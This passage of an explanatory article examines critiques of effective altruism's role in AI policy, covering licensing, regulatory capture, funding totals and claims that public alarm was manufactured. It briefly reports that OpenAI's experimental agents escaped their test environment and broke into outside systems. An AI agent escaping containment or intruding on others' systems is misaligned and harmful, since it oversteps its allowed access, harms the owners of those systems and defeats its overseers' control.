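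Some lawmakers took the warnings seriously. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But policy still addressed present harms. Biden's order, where the network's influence is best documented, also set out principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. It directed agencies to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian had co-written. Even section 4 covered labelling AI-made images and preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

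Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. By July 2026 it had not required companies to test advanced models before release. The two agendas can also involve the same tools. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress might still have done more about present harms if it had heard less about extinction, but lawmakers are not known to have dropped any bill on present harms for that reason.

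Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a related claim, that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, they reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

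The result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where a committee that holds a hearing on one danger has to postpone a hearing on another. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while the critics are concerned about years of funding for staff and research.

### Licensing and regulatory capture

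Critics expect licensing to lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, and stressed that it was "not a RAND report". Hiday said Alstott wanted it kept private because it was unfinished.

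Although the proposal was confidential, Matheny publicly called for licensing the same month, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023), and later recommended it to the House Science Committee. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also came to favour licensing, as did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An Open Philanthropy grant had supported Scharre's work at the think tank in 2020. By September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in a plan for legislation, but Congress did not enact it.

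Critics argue that licences protect large companies because getting one is expensive. A company would have to convince the government that it could develop its model safely, which takes testers, lawyers and time. Much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size, so OpenAI could spread it over a large revenue, while a new competitor might have to give up. Raji concluded that only "a subset of companies" could cope, and that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Alstott's wording partly supports her, because he wanted licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, so limiting who could have them was part of the purpose.

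Levine argued the opposite. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies with vast resources, while start-ups that built less dangerous systems would be exempt and gain an advantage. Whether he is right depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and on what a start-up wants to do. A start-up that builds an app on a small model would escape the rules, but one that hoped to overtake OpenAI would have to meet them just as it became a serious rival.

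The companies that critics expected to benefit were divided over licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition suggests that Matheny, who joined Anthropic's oversight trust that September, was not simply repeating the company's position when he recommended licensing. Raji could still be right, since a rule can help a company that did not ask for it.

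California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets developers' duties by computing power and revenue. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Alstott's testimony and Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Covered developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers of powerful models to report incidents of critical harm, according to Rubin.

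The California law supports Levine on one point, that lawmakers can regulate the most powerful models and leave most start-ups alone. More small companies will cross the computing threshold as chips improve, but the revenue test protects them. The law is not evidence for or against Raji's argument, because developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill before it passed, already published the kind of safety policy it requires, so the new duty added little to what the company was doing. A large company can gain from a mild law like this if it takes the place of a stricter one.

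The secret federal framework of 2026 has drawn a complaint much like Raji's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies object to it and that critics warn the government may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". The companies taking part know the rules and help officials choose which "trusted partners" see new models early. Sacks, one of effective altruism's fiercest opponents, helped negotiate the terms. Rules can therefore favour established companies even when they require no licences and effective altruists did not help bring them about.

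### Is the movement too close to the companies?

Critics on the left also argue that effective altruists are too close to AI companies to restrain them. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru object that the movement mostly asks how to build human-level AI safely and seldom asks whether to build it at all. The critics expect people who work for the leading companies or have funded them to prefer rules the companies can accept, such as testing and reporting, to rules that would stop them.

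Moskovitz has defended his investment in Anthropic, telling Bordelon that "strategic investments to promote safety and security can elevate attention". But this strategy works only while the company succeeds. If Anthropic fell behind its competitors, it would lose much of its power to set an example, so a donor who relies on that example has a reason to want the company to keep up in the race.

Defenders reply that people inside a company can restrain it in ways that outsiders cannot. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of CSET, had ties to effective altruism. Cruz's letter describes McCauley as an advocate of the movement. Altman was back within days, and both women left the board. Their vote is evidence against the charge that closeness to a company makes people timid, but their defeat supports the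 critics' doubt that a board seat gives anyone real control.

The charge also fits the 2023 proposals poorly. In testimony, Alstott envisaged holding back models that failed a safety review, which goes well beyond reporting. Matheny asked for licences. The demand to halt development came from a different part of the AI safety world, in a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose backers include Elon Musk's foundation. The letter called for a six-month pause.

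Critics complain both that effective altruists are too close to the companies and that they want too much regulation. These complaints can be consistent, because costly rules can hold back a whole industry and still protect its leaders if newcomers find them harder to comply with. Cruz thought Biden's order would "discourage AI innovation and protect powerful and established AI companies". But the order is a poor example, because its main reporting duties for general-purpose models applied only to those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That was several times more than any developer had used when Alstott testified, and newcomers were the least likely to reach it.

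Sacks's complaint that the movement's rules would handicap American companies is harder to reconcile with the left's criticism, because Torres and Gebru think the movement helps those companies keep building. The same rule cannot both cripple OpenAI and leave it unrestrained, but each criticism fits some proposals better than others. Sacks has a stronger case against a licence that lets officials block a model, while the left has a stronger case against a reporting duty that lets the company release it anyway.

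## Was public alarm about AI manufactured?

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the most detailed case that public alarm about AI was manufactured. Weiss-Blatt first made it in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year's "AI panic" published that December, arguing that a few donors connected with effective altruism had supplied most of the money for work on existential risk from AI. In this account, the money built a large network of organisations, whose warnings of extinction spread through the press and lobbying into politicians' talking points. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt called the network a "top-down movement" and named Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as its main funders.

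Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, agrees that its money helped build the field. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

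It is harder to show that these organisations caused the alarm. Weiss-Blatt's best example is the Center for AI Safety, which got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy and organised the May 2023 letter on extinction that made a New York Times headline. But Weiss-Blatt's own history of that year includes causes unconnected with the donors. In that account, the turning point came in February, when the Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. News outlets then competed for the most outlandish claims. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, got nearly 90% of its funds from Elon Musk by Weiss-Blatt's count. Many people signed that letter without believing AI threatened human existence.

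In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt also accused the movement of hiding its interest in AI, using old forum posts and a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman to argue that leaders attracted recruits with global poverty and introduced them to AI risk later. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI-risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". These posts support the complaint that the movement misled newcomers. They fit poorly with the claim that public alarm was manufactured, because people who wanted to frighten the public would be unlikely to advise each other to keep quiet. By 2023 some had changed their approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once argued that AI risk should not be the movement's public face, gave a TED talk on it and wrote in TIME that governments should shut down large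 AI training runs.

### What the billion-dollar totals count

Weiss-Blatt has published several totals, which differ mainly in whether they include the Future of Life Institute.

| Total | What Weiss-Blatt counted |
|---|---|
| $500 million (December 2023) | Funding since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
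| $883 million | A larger summary, also from public data |
| $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | The two totals above, each with the Future of Life Institute's $665 million added |
| $1.6 billion (December 2024) | The institute's $665 million and a higher figure for Open Philanthropy, about $780 million instead of $735 million |

The 2023 figure came from effective-altruist organisations' websites and two public collections of grant data. Weiss-Blatt excluded work on present harms such as bias and the loss of privacy. The corrections for the Future of Life Institute appeared in a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* reproduces. The last total, $1.59 billion, seems to come from adding $45 million to Open Philanthropy's share, which raises the earlier total from $883 million to $928 million, and then adding the institute's money.

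The $665 million is what the institute received by converting a large gift of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, regardless of how much it has since spent. This one gift makes up about two-fifths of the $1.6 billion. Open Philanthropy's grants are closer to spending, although a grant can cover several years, as CSET's first one did. Weiss-Blatt also counted as AI money all of Open Philanthropy's grants for "global catastrophic risks" and for building up that field, but both categories are broader than AI.

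Much of what donors spend on AI pays for research. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Berger's letter. Policy work is expensive too, but think tanks like CSET mostly address officials. The grants that Weiss-Blatt lists for reaching the general public are far smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another, Rational Animations. Together, these grants are less than 1% of the $1.6 billion total. There may be other such grants, but that total is a poor measure of how much anyone spent on alarming the public.

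### Does AI now get more than global health?

The totals stop in 2024, and spending has grown since. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis used a grants database to examine Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. He found that of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, appeared to contradict this the same month when he said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had for many years received "much more money than AI".

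Davis and Robinson can both be right, because Davis counted one funder's grants in one year and Robinson was talking about the whole movement over many years. The charity evaluator GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and Davis's count leaves out most of that money. A rough estimate in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* is that about 50% of the movement's giving goes to global health and about 30% to catastrophic risks, up from 20% in 2024. Robinson's statement therefore holds, but the gap between the two causes is narrowing.

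Davis's figures also depend on the categories used. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than the database records. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) counts over $400 million for people and farm animals, a much wider category than Davis's global health and development. A contributor to *Historical EA funding data*, a discussion on the movement's forum, warned that the 2025 figures depend heavily on when organisations publish their grants, and that no clear line separates effective-altruist funders from others. The balance may also shift again, since Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July and is expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

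Davis's complaint is different from Weiss-Blatt's. He thinks AI safety funding mostly circulates among effective altruists, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Spending money that way could build a profession but would be an inefficient way to scare the public.

### The charge reaches the White House

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed "propaganda money" from what he called the Doomer Industrial Complex, according to Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

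The comparison does not establish that conclusion. The two countries differ in press, politics and job markets, and a person can think AI does more harm than good without having heard of extinction risk. To isolate the effect of the donors' money, Sacks would need to compare people who saw the messages they funded with similar people who did not.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The statement answered the suggestion that the funder was peddling science fiction but did not address whether its grants had changed public opinion.

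The attacks became an administration campaign in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Trump called the fears a hoax on par with "Russiagate" and told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Scribner. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Officials also promoted the message in memes, Semafor reported (Gold, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, 2026).

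Later that month a memo on effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Some press reports called it a White House memo, but its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, according to Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026). The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". He or she also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the movement's network, and described his sister's marriage to Holden Karnofsky as part of "the Anthropic knot". Amodei denies being a member of the movement. Most of the passages Curi and Caputo describe are about the movement's values and family ties, which have little bearing on why the public worries about AI.

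Nolan and Forlini think the campaign was an attempt by opponents of regulation to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. That would explain why officials attacked a movement most voters had never heard of, but the accusation could still be true.

### Is there evidence of coordination?

The most specific accusation appeared in a student newspaper, the Stanford Review, in October 2026. Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. On July 21, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

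The letter's organisers disclosed organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The nonprofits' links to effective altruism are looser than their link to the campaign. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley's time as a director. Encode's disclosed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

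Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated in April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its funding from Public First, an advocacy group whose main funder is Anthropic. The donation shows that Adler and Anthropic backed the same cause. But he donated three months before the incident, so the donation cannot have been a response to it.

Wang also points out that two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, put forward AI bills within two days of the disclosure, and that Anthropic ranks first or second among their campaign contributors. The contributions are on record, but they do not show that Anthropic asked for the bills. One would expect shared employers, donors and forum accounts in a small field that a few funders built. Collecting 1,300 signatures in a week takes organisation, as any open letter does. To show premeditation, Wang would need something like a plan or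 message from before July 21.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a similar accusation about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that more than a hundred million people read within a day. Goertzel argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the company and timed his exit with the help of a practised network. Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon also left two months before his shares vested, which is hard to explain if he was only performing, but his sincerity would not rule out professional help with publicity.

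In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reports a more direct example of funding for shared messaging. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The centre's co-founder, Tristan Harris, later helped prompt the documentary *The AI Doc* by approaching its producers about generative AI, and he appears in it. The grant is evidence that a donor wanted organisations to speak alike, but it does not show that the donor commissioned the film.

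### Reporters on donors' money

Donors also reach the public through newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets and pays their salaries. The center's funders include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, says fellows can stay for up to two years.

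As with Horizon's fellowships in Congress, the funding creates a conflict of interest even if every fellow is fair. The Washington Examiner says that fellows go on to write stories that amplify the donors' concerns. But reporters who apply for an AI fellowship may already have those concerns, and editors at the host newsroom still decide what to print. Showing that the funding distorted coverage would require more evidence, such as a comparison of fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, or proof that a funder had influenced a story.

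Readers can judge the coverage better if they know who pays for it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* asks journalists to go further and explain how much effective altruism and the related rationalist community shaped the whole debate about AI risk. That would be useful background, although describing only one side's backers would give readers a lopsided picture.

### Did the warnings move the public?

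Weiss-Blatt has also argued that warnings of extinction did not work. A 2026 issue of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, summarised in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, reported on a study under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings" and described years of extinction narratives that had "failed to resonate with the public".

This is a serious problem for Sacks, because if the warnings did not move ordinary people, they cannot explain why ordinary people distrust AI. It is less of a problem for Weiss-Blatt, whose 2023 argument was mainly about the press and politicians, since politicians can take up warnings that voters ignore. But the network's influence on politicians also had limits. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the panic peaked and then fell in 2024, when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that the network supported, although by then the network had grown to hundreds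 of organisations.

The donors' earlier strategy supports the same conclusion. For a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Paid videos for a mass audience came later. The advocacy group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million. In April 2026 its founder, Andrea Miotti, still saw a "massive awareness gap with the public".

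By September the public seemed concerned about AI. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini add that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The poll does not show when or why people came to see AI as a risk. People who tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may also do nothing about it, so the result does not refute the study in Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, which was also about whether people would act.

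Paid messages may well have contributed, since headlines about catastrophe raised worry in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and ControlAI was paying to reach large audiences. But the events of summer 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and the company heads' warnings, are enough to explain the result without a decade of grants. People also fear more than extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and that these worries "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

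### Concern outside the movement

Adelstein also objected that rich people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, since a donor can fund a true warning as easily as a false one. But funding matters to anyone who judges the danger by how many organisations warn of it, because the opinions of groups that share the same few funders are not fully independent.

More independent people have also raised concerns, though some have ties of their own. Curi and Caputo report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development in 2026 after AI agents hacked outside companies. All three run or own businesses that could lose money in a slowdown. But Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI had received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Many safety staff who advise such companies also trained in programmes that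 the donors paid for. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective-altruist conference in October, was praising the movement's pioneers when he told AFP something close to what Weiss-Blatt alleges, that without them "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

The incidents are harder to attribute to donors. When Lieu introduced his bill, he said the danger was "no longer theoretical" and cited the Hugging Face break-in. Advocates may have shaped how people interpreted the break-in, but they did not cause OpenAI's agents to carry it out. Some activists also work without the donors' money. Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, whose protest slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All", as a loose grassroots group of volunteers without the billionaire funding common elsewhere in the field.

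Companies also pay to shape opinion. Meta spent more than twice as much on lobbying in 2025 as Open Philanthropy gave the two YouTube channels in total, and the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft are promoting a more positive message about AI. Anthropic, an AI company, now funds Public First's political advocacy on the side Sacks attributes to the donors, which complicates his account of a debate between industry and philanthropists.
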